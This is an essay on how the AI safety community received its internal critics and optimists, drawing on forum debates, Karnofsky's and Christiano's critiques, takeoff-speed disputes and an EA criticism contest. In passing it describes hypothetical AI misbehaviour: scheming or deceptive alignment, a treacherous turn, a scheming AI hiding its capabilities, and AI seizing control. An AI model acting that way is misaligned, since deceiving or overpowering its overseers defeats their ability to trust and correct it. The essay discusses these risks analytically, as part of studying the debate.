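# How the AI safety community has received its internal dissenters and optimists

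## The community, its critics and three accounts of how it treated them

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, bloggers, charities and donors who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and try to prevent it. It grew out of a few blogs and one small institute in the 2000s. Its members now also work in governments and the leading AI companies.

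For almost as long as the community has existed, some of its members have said its central fears are overstated. A dissenter is someone who takes part in the community, through its forums, institutes or funding, and publicly rejects one of its central arguments. An optimist is a dissenter who thinks advanced AI will probably be controllable or well-behaved with ordinary effort.

People disagree about how the community treated its critics. Some say it answered their arguments. Others say it absorbed the critics, or the parts of their criticism it could accept, but kept its existing beliefs. A third account is that it marginalized them. Whether the critics were right is a separate question, because a community can listen patiently to a correct critic without being convinced, or treat a mistaken one badly.

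### The forums, the institutes and the money

The community's oldest venue, the group blog Overcoming Bias, had a dissenter among its founders. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the blog began in November 2006 with two principal contributors: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist. Yudkowsky thought AI might overtake humanity very suddenly. Hanson disagreed, and they debated the question on the blog in 2008. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the seed of a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The history attributes the split to a drift in the blog's topics rather than to the disagreement about AI.

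LessWrong nearly died in 2015 and 2016. A team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017 with full-time developers, and it remains the main place where people argue about AI risk at length. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the net score, called karma, affects what other readers see. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, is among the site's most upvoted posts.

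The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, which hosts technical work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI smarter than its makers to keep acting in their interests. Only approved members can post there directly. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its leading thinkers first focused on global poverty, but by 2019, according to Justen, they regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century.

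The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, holds the most pessimistic view. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and Nate Soares is its president, according to Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. AI Impacts, a much smaller group that Katja Grace helped found, collects evidence on how AI is likely to develop and publishes material both supporting and questioning the case for alarm.

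The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has funded AI safety since 2015 and that the couple has given over $4 billion through it across all causes. Justen, whose employer is partly funded by Coefficient Giving grants, counts more than $530 million in funding for AI risk since it made the subject an official focus in 2016.

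That funder's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, was initially a sceptic. He published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and came round over the following years. Karnofsky clearly wasn't marginalised, but because he gained influence after changing sides, his case is weak evidence about what happens to critics who don't.

### The argument that dissenters reject

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the standard argument for existential risk before listing the holes in it. "Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The basic case has three steps:

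1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Systems that do so are worth money, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. There are also "coherence arguments", which suggest that a system with roughly consistent goals will tend to make itself more consistent.
2. Those goals will probably be very bad for people, about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that is safe for a powerful system to pursue, or how to make sure that training instils the intended one. And most goals give a system some reason to seize resources and control.
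3. Such systems will be able to overpower us, either fast or by gradually gathering wealth and influence.

A dissenter needs to refute only one of the argument's three parts. Grace found gaps in all three and still concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely. People can therefore hold positions between accepting the argument and dismissing it, and much of the dispute is about how confident anyone is entitled to be.

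Grace assembled the outline from "countless conversations" and assorted reading, because there was no agreed text to cite. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, optimists who run the AI company Mechanize, complain about this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They say that they want to engage with their critics but can find no standard argument to respond to. They have a point, because without a standard argument, defenders of the basic case can always say that a critic attacked the wrong version. But critics can also pick whichever version is easiest to attack.

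Nearly every dispute about the three steps involves fast takeoff, or "foom", a jump from modest to overwhelming AI capability so quick that one project could overtake the rest of the world. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Grace answers that feedback loops run at every speed (technology has long helped to improve technology), so the existence of a loop does not show that it will be fast.

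Scheming, or deceptive alignment, is when an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. If this happens, good behaviour in tests is no longer good evidence of the system's goals.

Fast takeoff supports only the quick version of step three, and someone who rejects it can still expect people to lose control over decades. Scheming belongs to step two. Grace thought it plausible that an AI trained on human values would end up very close to them, since trained systems already reproduced human faces with few blatant errors. But Grace made an exception for a system that only pretends to share those values, whose real goals could be almost anything. Refuting either idea would weaken the basic case without defeating it, which is one reason both sides can leave the same exchange believing they won.

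### Stop, or make it safer on the way

The community is itself divided over what to do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article, describes Soares speaking at a San Francisco protest the month before, where marchers called on AI companies to pause if all the others would. The insider essay *Have we already lost?*, also from 2026, counted it as good news that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded out of concern for safety, was keeping up in the race, and that improvised alignment methods had kept working at higher capability levels than some had expected. People inside the companies disagree too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned publicly in September and accused the industry of racing to superintelligence.

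This makes it harder to say who counts as an "optimist". Someone who wants to halt development may see a safety researcher at Anthropic as a hopeless optimist, but that researcher is not a dissenter if they accept every step of the basic case and simply think the work is worth attempting.

Complaints that criticism is silenced also come from the more worried end of the community. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, blames "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" for the community's failure to challenge the AI companies sooner. If that is right, the community habitually avoids some conflicts, for reasons that may have little to do with whether a critic is hopeful or gloomy about AI.

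### Three kinds of dissenter

Dissenters reach their doubts by different routes, and they have different things to lose.

Hanson is a longtime sceptic who rejected the idea of a sudden AI takeover before LessWrong existed and has never had to retract anything. Alex Turner is a researcher who became more optimistic after doing formal work on why AI systems might seek power. David Thorstad is a philosopher who tests the community's arguments in academic papers and on a blog.

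Hanson is a tenured economist whose salary does not depend on safety funders, so the community can do little to him beyond ignoring him. A safety researcher's colleagues and prospective employers are mostly inside the field, which makes a change of mind professionally risky but also harder to dismiss as ignorance. Philosophers earn their standing from journals and universities, not from forum votes, although effective altruist donors have funded much of the academic work on these questions. Any test of fair treatment has to account for these differences, because being ignored by a forum is a different harm from losing a job.

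### Engaged, absorbed, marginalised

The community engaged with a critique if the people it criticised replied specifically and said what they conceded and what they did not. A long comment thread or a friendly mention in someone's reading list is not enough by itself.

The community absorbed a critic, or part of a critique, if it accepted them without changing its main conclusions. This is not necessarily a fault, because a group that hears a half-right objection should accept the right half and keep the rest of its view. Absorption is a fault only when the group leaves out the part that would have changed its mind.

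The community marginalised a critic if that person lost visibility, standing, money or work because of their conclusion, whatever the quality of their argument. A careless post that few people read is not by itself evidence of marginalisation. If an equally careless post arguing that AI will kill everyone would have done fine, then the conclusion made the difference. This is hard to show because such closely matched cases are rare.

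One critic can meet all three definitions. Engagement is about whether the community replies to the critic, absorption is about whether it adopts the critic's ideas, and marginalisation is about what happens to the critic personally. For example, a researcher might get a careful rebuttal one year, see half of the objection become common opinion a few years later, and meanwhile lose a grant because the funder dislikes the other half.

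At least two of the three accounts overlap in the dispute over takeoff speed. Yudkowsky debated Hanson at length in 2008. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued for a slow takeoff. *What just happened?* describes his work as building in some ways on Hanson's side of that debate, and takes the view that events have vindicated Christiano against Yudkowsky on the point. But Christiano still treated advanced AI as a serious danger and described more gradual ways for things to go wrong. So part of the sceptic's case became respectable while the main worry survived. This does not show whether Hanson's own standing suffered because he made the argument early.

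### Four questions that divide the accounts

Judging whether the strongest critiques got real answers requires comparing the best critique with the best reply, rather than counting replies. But the people involved disagree even about what a good critique is. In the comments on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 LessWrong post about the two camps, one reader argued that experts who think safe AI is achievable must publicly defend that view against strong technical objections. Another replied that there was no consensus on which objections were strong, and that on some points people were just repeating, with growing frustration, arguments that had failed to persuade the first time. That commenter listed the likelihood of foom among the live disputes, seventeen years after Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it.

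The forums' rules might also filter by quality or by conclusion. Karma affects who gets read, and a user with a low score can face a rate limit, which caps how often they may post or comment. Such rules can be neutral as written and still penalize dissenters if voters downvote whatever they dislike. *What just happened?* describes one such vote. Its writer returned to an old post that challenged the community's reluctance to confront AI companies and discovered their own strong downvote, probably cast out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. This is a single vote, with a motive reconstructed years later, and it concerned a critic of the companies rather than an optimist. Still, it shows that even someone trying to be fair can downvote a post because they dislike its message.

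It is hard to judge whether money and jobs depend on the conclusion, because it isn't obvious which conclusion the money favours. Open Philanthropy paid for research premised on AI being dangerous, but it also had close ties to Anthropic, which builds AI. Justen recounts that Moskovitz invested early in the company, and that Karnofsky married one of its founders and joined it in 2025. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, whose writer is pessimistic about alignment, asserts without figures that far more funding goes to making the transition safe than to stopping the race. If there is a financial pull, it may be towards thinking AI dangerous enough to need safety research but manageable enough to keep building. That would disadvantage both Hanson and the protesters outside Anthropic's office.

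Without some idea of what fair treatment would look like, almost any event can fit almost any account. A cancer charity can fairly turn down an applicant who thinks cancer research is pointless, and nobody owes every critic a reply or a salary. But if a field hires people for believing its premise, its experts will believe it, and outsiders should give their agreement less weight. Some insiders worry about a version of this. Transformer cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's big mistakes, and being "too insular" was among the most common answers. However, the complaints the article goes on to quote are about the field's dealings with the public and with power, not its treatment of dissenters.

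## The case that critics were answered on the merits

People who hold this view think the community rewards good criticism better than most groups would. They say that most of those who complain of hostility wrote something weak or repeated a point that regulars had already argued over many times, and that readers downvoted it for that reason. They can cite prizes that funders have offered for sceptical essays, and Joe Carlsmith's public welcome to critics of his work on scheming. Their main evidence is two LessWrong posts, from 2012 and 2022, that criticised Yudkowsky's views at length and became among the most popular in the site's history.

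### Four kinds of post

A member of the LessWrong team wrote *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) to explain new limits on users with many downvotes. It includes an answer to users who suspect that readers are just punishing them for disagreeing. The answer is a grid, which sorts posts and comments by quality and by whether they fit the site's consensus:

| | Low quality | High quality |
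|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | Usually some upvotes, or many if the post is funny or moving | Usually plenty of upvotes |
| **Contrarian** | Usually some downvotes, or many if the post is rude | Usually a great many upvotes |

The writer added that mediocre contrarian posts tend to get a few upvotes, so a good critic should do at least as well as a good conformist. The writer also thought many readers wanted well-written attacks on the consensus, and that the people who complained about downvotes were mostly arguing badly or repeating old arguments without addressing the standard rebuttals. The writer granted that readers sometimes downvote people just for disagreeing, and would have been "quite worried" if it happened a lot.

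This impression comes from someone well placed to form one, since the moderators look over about twenty posts and comments from newer users every day, but it isn't a count. A moderator who shares the consensus will also probably find arguments against it a little weaker than they are, as most people do with views they reject.

The low-quality column also shows marginalisation on a small scale, because a weak post gains votes if it agrees with the consensus and loses them if it doesn't. The writer accepted that it was reasonable to ask whether this was fair, but basically trusted the karma system to separate bad material from material that was at least plausibly good.

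Some arguments are also hard for voters to judge. One user complained under the post that correct technical statements got downvotes unless enough readers already knew they were true. A team member agreed that this was a real problem and that the system probably shouldn't have limited that user, but noted that cranks also write technical-looking comments.

### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

In 2012 Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, and people kept asking it about MIRI, then still called the Singularity Institute. He had written on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three objections to the institute's reasoning and several more to how it was run, and concluded that donors would probably do more for its mission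 by withholding money than by giving it.

The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give a superhuman AI a goal it could pursue without ruining the world. Karnofsky's first objection was that switching on such an AI would have a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the safety argument and found no flaw. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

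Karnofsky's second objection, which became the best known, was that advanced AI could work as a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps is a tool in his sense. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent works out which action scores best and then carries it out. Karnofsky reasoned from existing software, all of which, as far as he knew, either was a tool or could easily run as one. He argued that a tool AI would have no motive to deceive anyone, and could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. He had found almost nothing from the institute on the idea. The closest was an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, which Karnofsky found vague.

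His third objection was that the institute's scenario relied on a sudden jump to general AI, which nobody had publicly argued for. If specialised tools kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter.

He then criticised the organisation for lacking impressive endorsements and for having staff who seemed to believe they were unusually rational without having the achievements to show for it. He also pointed out that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

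Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had already seen a draft of Karnofsky's post. He agreed with some of the complaints, especially those about past management, and thought the rest, including the tool argument, were wrong but had never been clearly answered in writing. In the comments, he listed what had changed since September 2011 and at times criticized the institute more harshly than Karnofsky had. He wrote that it had gone years without a donor database or a strategic plan, although a *For Dummies* book on running a nonprofit recommended both. Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky and ranked the post alongside his own debate with Hanson.

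Other readers disputed the tool argument. One argued that the most useful plans would be too complicated for people to understand, so a tool could take over the world through users who followed its directions. A systems administrator argued that people would turn tools into agents to save themselves work, and described routinely writing programs that answered a question and then letting them act without supervision once they proved reliable. Another commenter thought the mathematics of a safe tool was almost as hard to get right as that of a safe agent, but did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

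Yudkowsky published a full reply on tool AI that June. Muehlhauser followed in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), which argued that AI was probably the most important existential risk and that the institute could reduce many kinds of AI risk more efficiently than other groups. He promised that he or a colleague would answer every question readers submitted in a set format. Karnofsky responded to both men in the comments, and the conversation continued for years. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records the three discussing the institute's plans. Muehlhauser explained in the three men's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014) that he had guessed wrong about Karnofsky's views the last time and wanted to be "unconfused".

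This was engagement by any reasonable standard. Few charities would treat someone who advised their donors to stop giving so well.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Four years later Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. He called this a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, doesn't list the institute's written replies among the causes, so it doesn't support the reading that good replies won him over.

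In 2012 he assumed that the relevant experts had strong arguments against the institute and weren't bothering to make them. The tool argument was his best guess at those arguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He came to think that most of their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks, and were either uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious.

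Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. None of the AI researchers he saw commenting used his tool argument. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. It mattered less to him that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, made agents look easier to build than tools, and that the institute had fixed some of the management problems he had complained about.

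The case supports the first account less clearly than its admirers suggest. Karnofsky did respond to evidence, because he had predicted that a good counterargument existed and then failed to find it. But he also thought Bostrom's message was very similar to what the institute had argued for years without much success, though Bostrom argued it more clearly and carefully. The reception from public figures and a mainstream researcher was a large part of what persuaded him. Standing seems to have affected who got a hearing on the alarmed side of the argument too.

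The experience also made him less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an idea, and he gave more weight to arguments that drew attention among effective altruists. That may well have been the right lesson from his own case, but it was discouraging for an outside expert who hoped to persuade Open Philanthropy that the worry was overblown. However, he wrote that he still sympathized a good deal with people who thought as he once had.

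Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for a foreign-policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said part of its appeal was a network well outside his usual one. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he was at Anthropic and believed humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible.

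### Christiano's 2022 disagreements

*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* calls Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* a sort of spiritual successor to Karnofsky's critique. Christiano published it in June 2022, partly in response to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". He began with points of agreement, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity.

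Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky was about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that people must align the first truly dangerous AI correctly because they won't get a second try. Christiano agreed, but said researchers could still learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures on weaker systems. He also doubted that a single AI would suddenly invent decisive technology and kill everyone. He thought less capable systems would have transformed research or caused serious trouble in more mundane ways long before then. AI that improves AI, in his view, would probably look like ordinary research and development that gets faster over time.

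Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the remedy. Yudkowsky thought someone would have to use AI for a "pivotal act", a single drastic intervention that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous system. Christiano thought this was misguided because well-behaved AI could reduce the risk in less dramatic ways, such as advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the danger. He also complained that Yudkowsky was far more confident than his arguments justified.

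Readers made Christiano's post one of the most upvoted on the site. That counts in the community's favour, because he was contradicting its most famous member on the questions that member cared about most. It is less clear that voters were rewarding good argument, because Christiano stated most of his disagreements with little support. Readers trusted him to have reasons, and they had grounds to. He had spent years on the problem, and in the 2013 strategy conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser described mathematical work that Christiano was developing out of one of the institute's workshops. An unknown writer with the same list would probably have been received less warmly.

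### Whether one famous critique proves openness

LessWrong commenters were already arguing in 2012 about how the site treated its critics. Karnofsky's post had become the most upvoted in the site's history, a position it held for a long time. Muehlhauser said he would now "laugh harder than ever" at people who called the site a Yudkowsky cult that suppressed dissent. One commenter replied that critics without Karnofsky's credentials stayed in the less prominent Discussion section, where hardly anyone noticed them. Muehlhauser answered that authors mostly chose the section themselves, and he linked to several other critical posts, many of which were also among the most upvoted ever.

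Yudkowsky had called Karnofsky's post only the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute, after Hanson's. This annoyed people who had been criticising it for years. Wei Dai noted that others on the site had already made many of the same points, and that Karnofsky had quoted one of Wei Dai's own comments. Another reader cited Katja Grace's objections to fast takeoff and protested against defining "informed" so narrowly that almost nobody qualified. Yudkowsky may simply have missed the earlier criticism, which was scattered over hundreds of comment threads. Still, an argument already on the site got far more attention once the head of a respected charity evaluator repeated it.

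A different commenter doubted that the post had told readers anything they disagreed with. The commenter said its points had been "bubbling beneath the surface" for a long time and that most people probably saw it as a good summary of what they already thought. If so, Karnofsky disagreed with the institute but not with the voters, and his success is weak evidence of how they treat conclusions they dislike.

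In the same thread, Yudkowsky misremembered who had removed a notorious old post. One reader knew he was wrong but kept quiet, expecting him to react badly. But when Wei Dai corrected him with a quotation, Yudkowsky retracted the claim and thanked him.

Karnofsky and Christiano both had high standing, and both thought advanced AI was dangerous. Karnofsky's first objection was in one respect more pessimistic than the institute's own view, since he expected its best efforts to end in catastrophe. His draft's readers included Cari Tuna and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky had said he would probably try to raise money for the institute if it convinced him, which gave the institute, a small charity, a strong reason to answer politely and at length.

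Defenders can reply that people earn standing by arguing well, so the best critics naturally have it. Muehlhauser's career supports this reply. He arrived at the institute as an intern in April 2011, was uncomfortable recommending it to donors, and was running it by November. Several readers who praised Karnofsky said that his post alone had impressed them. Christiano had earned his reputation through the kind of technical work that ought to count.

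This is a good but incomplete answer. That kind of standing comes from years of work on AI risk, and someone who thinks the risk is small has little reason to do that work. Such a critic usually needs a reputation earned elsewhere, as Karnofsky had.

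## The case that criticism was absorbed without changing conclusions

People who think the AI safety community absorbed its critics disagree about whether that was a bad thing. Some say good objections become common ground, and newcomers learn them without knowing they were ever disputed. Others say members praise criticism, and even pay for it, but it doesn't change what they believe or fund.

A community can absorb criticism in three ways. Members can give up a premise but defend the same conclusion with other premises. They can recruit the critic. Or they can make criticism a genre with its own conventions and rewards, so that writing it becomes another way of taking part in the community.

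### How gradual takeoff became the common view

Fast takeoff is the clearest example of a premise that most of the community gave up. Hanson had argued for gradual change long before, but Christiano's version of the argument, in a 2018 post, was the one that spread. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be a drastic acceleration.

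The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarised a late 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano argued that before anyone can build an impressive machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse but still useful one. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before AI that is great at it, and should already be changing the economy when the better AI arrives.

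Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful weaker version. A nuclear bomb either works or it doesn't, and the step from chimps to humans took only about a quadrupling of neurons but led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimps for scientific ability, whereas AI companies will select for usefulness and so are unlikely to miss a huge, easy improvement. Yudkowsky also doubted that smooth progress would show up in economic statistics, because regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads and a scheming AI might hide its capabilities. The exchange persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimp comparison. Christiano still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

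By June 2025 Christiano's side had largely won over the field, according to the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who still expected a sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he wrote that most of his colleagues considered that scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He guessed that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety saw language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. These are impressions, not survey results, though Byrnes had no reason to exaggerate how outnumbered he was. Yudkowsky conceded that year that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. But he had also come out ahead of Christiano in a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the evidence did not all favor Christiano.

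The community also conceded less than the word "slow" suggests. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so much of what people now call slow would have been moderate to Bostrom. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but not something anyone should try to ski down. Hanson, who had compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, could fairly say that this was not his view.

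### Which arguments survive

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works out which arguments depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It takes *Superintelligence* as the main statement of the older case for AI risk.

| Argument for danger | If takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|
| One AI gets far enough ahead of all the others to take over alone | Mostly fails, because rival systems would be nearly as capable |
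| Nobody can learn to align AI by trial and error | Weaker, because earlier systems would fail in visible ways |
| AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win (a "treacherous turn") | Weaker, because less capable systems would probably try this and get caught |
| AIs with the wrong goals gradually come to decide what happens | Survives, because it only requires AIs to be more capable than people |
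| People misuse AI, it makes a great-power war likelier, or competition erodes human values | Survives, but these dangers rarely threaten human existence |

Adamczewski noticed that the surviving arguments were also the less developed ones, scattered across a few blog posts. It wasn't clear, for example, why people couldn't fix misaligned AI while it was still weak. A reader who summarised the essay replied that early flaws might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people might keep using a flawed system because it was useful enough. The reader expected humanity to cope, but mostly out of general faith in it, and wanted a more concrete reason.

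People still dispute whether AI can be made safe by trial and error. Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tied the book's argument to foom. In the comments on a rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that "foom" had been too extreme a word, but maintained that the book's scenario makes no sense without a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. The book's defenders reply that Yudkowsky's point about having no second try holds even if AI improves gradually. Optimists answer that there will be no clear line between safe and dangerous systems, and that people will learn from each generation how to handle the next. The two sides therefore disagree about how closely the last harmless system will resemble the first dangerous one.

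### When it is reasonable to keep the conclusion

Someone who gives up a premise should usually change their probability estimate, even if their conclusion stays the same. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff a 70 percent chance, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if takeoff is fast and 30 percent if it is slow. Their overall estimate is 65 percent (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they then cut the chance of fast takeoff to 20 percent, and nothing else changes, their estimate should fall to 40 percent. That risk is still alarming and would justify most of the same work, but anyone who stayed at 65 percent would need to explain why.

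There are acceptable explanations. They might think a slow takeoff is just as dangerous, though *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it is safer. Or they might have received bad news about something else, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive.

It is harder to find out whether people's estimates changed. Byrnes puts "optimists" in quotation marks when he means colleagues who think the chance of doom is 50 percent or less, which suggests that alarming estimates remained normal after most of the field had dropped foom. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But at least one participant in the forum debates had the impression that researchers grew more optimistic as they accepted gradual takeoff. Dated estimates from the same people over time would be better evidence than anyone's impression.

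The people who made the newer arguments had mostly not relied on the old ones. Christiano's and Grace's worries did not depend on a sudden jump. One of Adamczewski's readers added that some of LessWrong's early worries, such as whether an AI that modifies itself would keep its values, had nothing to do with sudden growth. This counts against the suspicion that the community invented new reasons to keep a conclusion it was attached to.

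A critic who spent years refuting foom may still find that most of the field has stopped relying on it, is just as worried, and never announced the change. Barnett and colleagues' complaint that there is no standard argument to answer is strongest in this case.

### When critics join

Karnofsky, who went from critic to funder, is the best-known recruit. Critics who join can do a lot of good, because they know the weak points and colleagues will listen to them. But they stop being an outside check. Their remaining doubts become technical disagreements among people who all think the problem is worth working on, and the experts look more unanimous than before.

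It is hard to tell whether the community recruited a critic or persuaded them. If the critic first changed their mind, on evidence they can name, and then took the job, the community persuaded them. Karnofsky did so in that order and can name his evidence, so his case only weakly supports the unfavourable version.

A community can also absorb people by widening its boundaries, without changing anyone's mind. The same reader of Adamczewski's essay thought there must have been people in 2010 whose main fear was that bad people would use AI. They may have become part of the community only later, in which case its arguments became more varied because its membership did.

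Who stays in the community can also distort any count of its opinions. In one forum exchange, a participant suggested that nearly everyone who had really engaged with the arguments, except perhaps Hanson, thought AI posed a serious existential risk. Another replied that they had engaged with the arguments and were still sceptical. People who find the arguments weak tend to stop reading about them, so agreement among those who keep reading is weak evidence that the arguments are right.

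### The contest for critics

*Announcing a contest* (2022), posted on 1 June by three organisers under their EA Forum names, Lizka, finm and jtm, invited critical work on anything in effective altruism. The organisers planned to give out $100,000. They received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

Alex Bates won $25,000 for two entries, one of which rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and found that it lacked an analysis of uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an influential forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for a new approach to population ethics, the study of how to value lives that might or might not come to exist. Seven runners-up got $5,000 each, including Haydn Belfield, who warned that well-meaning people could talk themselves into an AI arms race. The other winners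 got $1,000 each, including David Thorstad for a paper on existential risk. By some accounts, he was otherwise mostly ignored. The judges gave another $1,000 to a commenter who had rebutted his paper.

Of the winning entries that the organisers described, only Lin's and Belfield's were mainly about AI, and neither challenged the basic case for worrying about it. Lin questioned a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, and Belfield took the danger for granted. James Fodor submitted a critique of the takeover scenarios that Karnofsky and Cotra had described, but it won nothing, though one judge listed it as a favourite. That might just reflect its quality. The contest also covered all of effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy ran a separate one on AI the next year.

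In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), published before the results came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the organizers wanted criticism of tactics and some strategy, but not of the underlying framework. He listed 21 assumptions he thought the contest rested on. He pointed out that an entry could count as critical even if it concluded that its target was broadly right. The judges gave him a lesser prize of $1,000, although many of them disagreed with his claims. He later called the post largely a failed experiment because he didn't think it had changed minds, and said that winning the prize had in a sense proved his point.

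Alexander took nearly the opposite view that July in *Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, arguing that effective altruists enjoyed sweeping criticism too much. A careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50 upvotes, while an attack on the movement's approach to development aid got 389. Psychiatrists, he wrote, will cheerfully agree that their profession is systemically racist, but get offended if someone asks why they prescribe s-ketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. The ketamine question implies that this particular doctor is failing patients and should learn about another drug, whereas the charge of racism is aimed at nobody in particular.

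His example from effective altruism was Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million in Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform. Sempere argued that the programme had done much less good than the funder's other programmes. The replies were polite, but Alexander sensed that the review had upset people. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, he explained that he had expected someone to argue that organisations welcome specific criticism to fend off deeper challenges, and that Mowshowitz had then more or less made that argument.

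The prizes don't fit either theory neatly. Bates's work on GiveWell's spreadsheets is the kind of criticism Mowshowitz expected the judges to like, but Gloor's entry sought to rethink a whole branch of ethics. Sempere's review, Alexander's example of criticism that hurts, won $5,000. So did Michael Nielsen's broad critique, which coined "EA judo" for the habit of telling a critic that a valid objection only makes effective altruism stronger. Several judges started using the phrase, which is the favourable kind of absorption if it helped them notice the habit in themselves, and the unfavourable kind if they just repeated it because it was clever.

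An attack on the basic case is specific, because it disputes a particular premise and gives reasons, and fundamental, because it threatens the field's reason for existing. Both writers' theories therefore predict a cool reception. Christiano's success in arguing for gradual takeoff is only a partial counterexample, because his argument did not challenge the field's main worry.

### What an effect would look like

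One judge who had read 170 entries found that most critics made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. The judge thought this could mean that the movement ignores criticism, or just that critics don't read each other. A record of what happened after each critique would help show which explanation is right.

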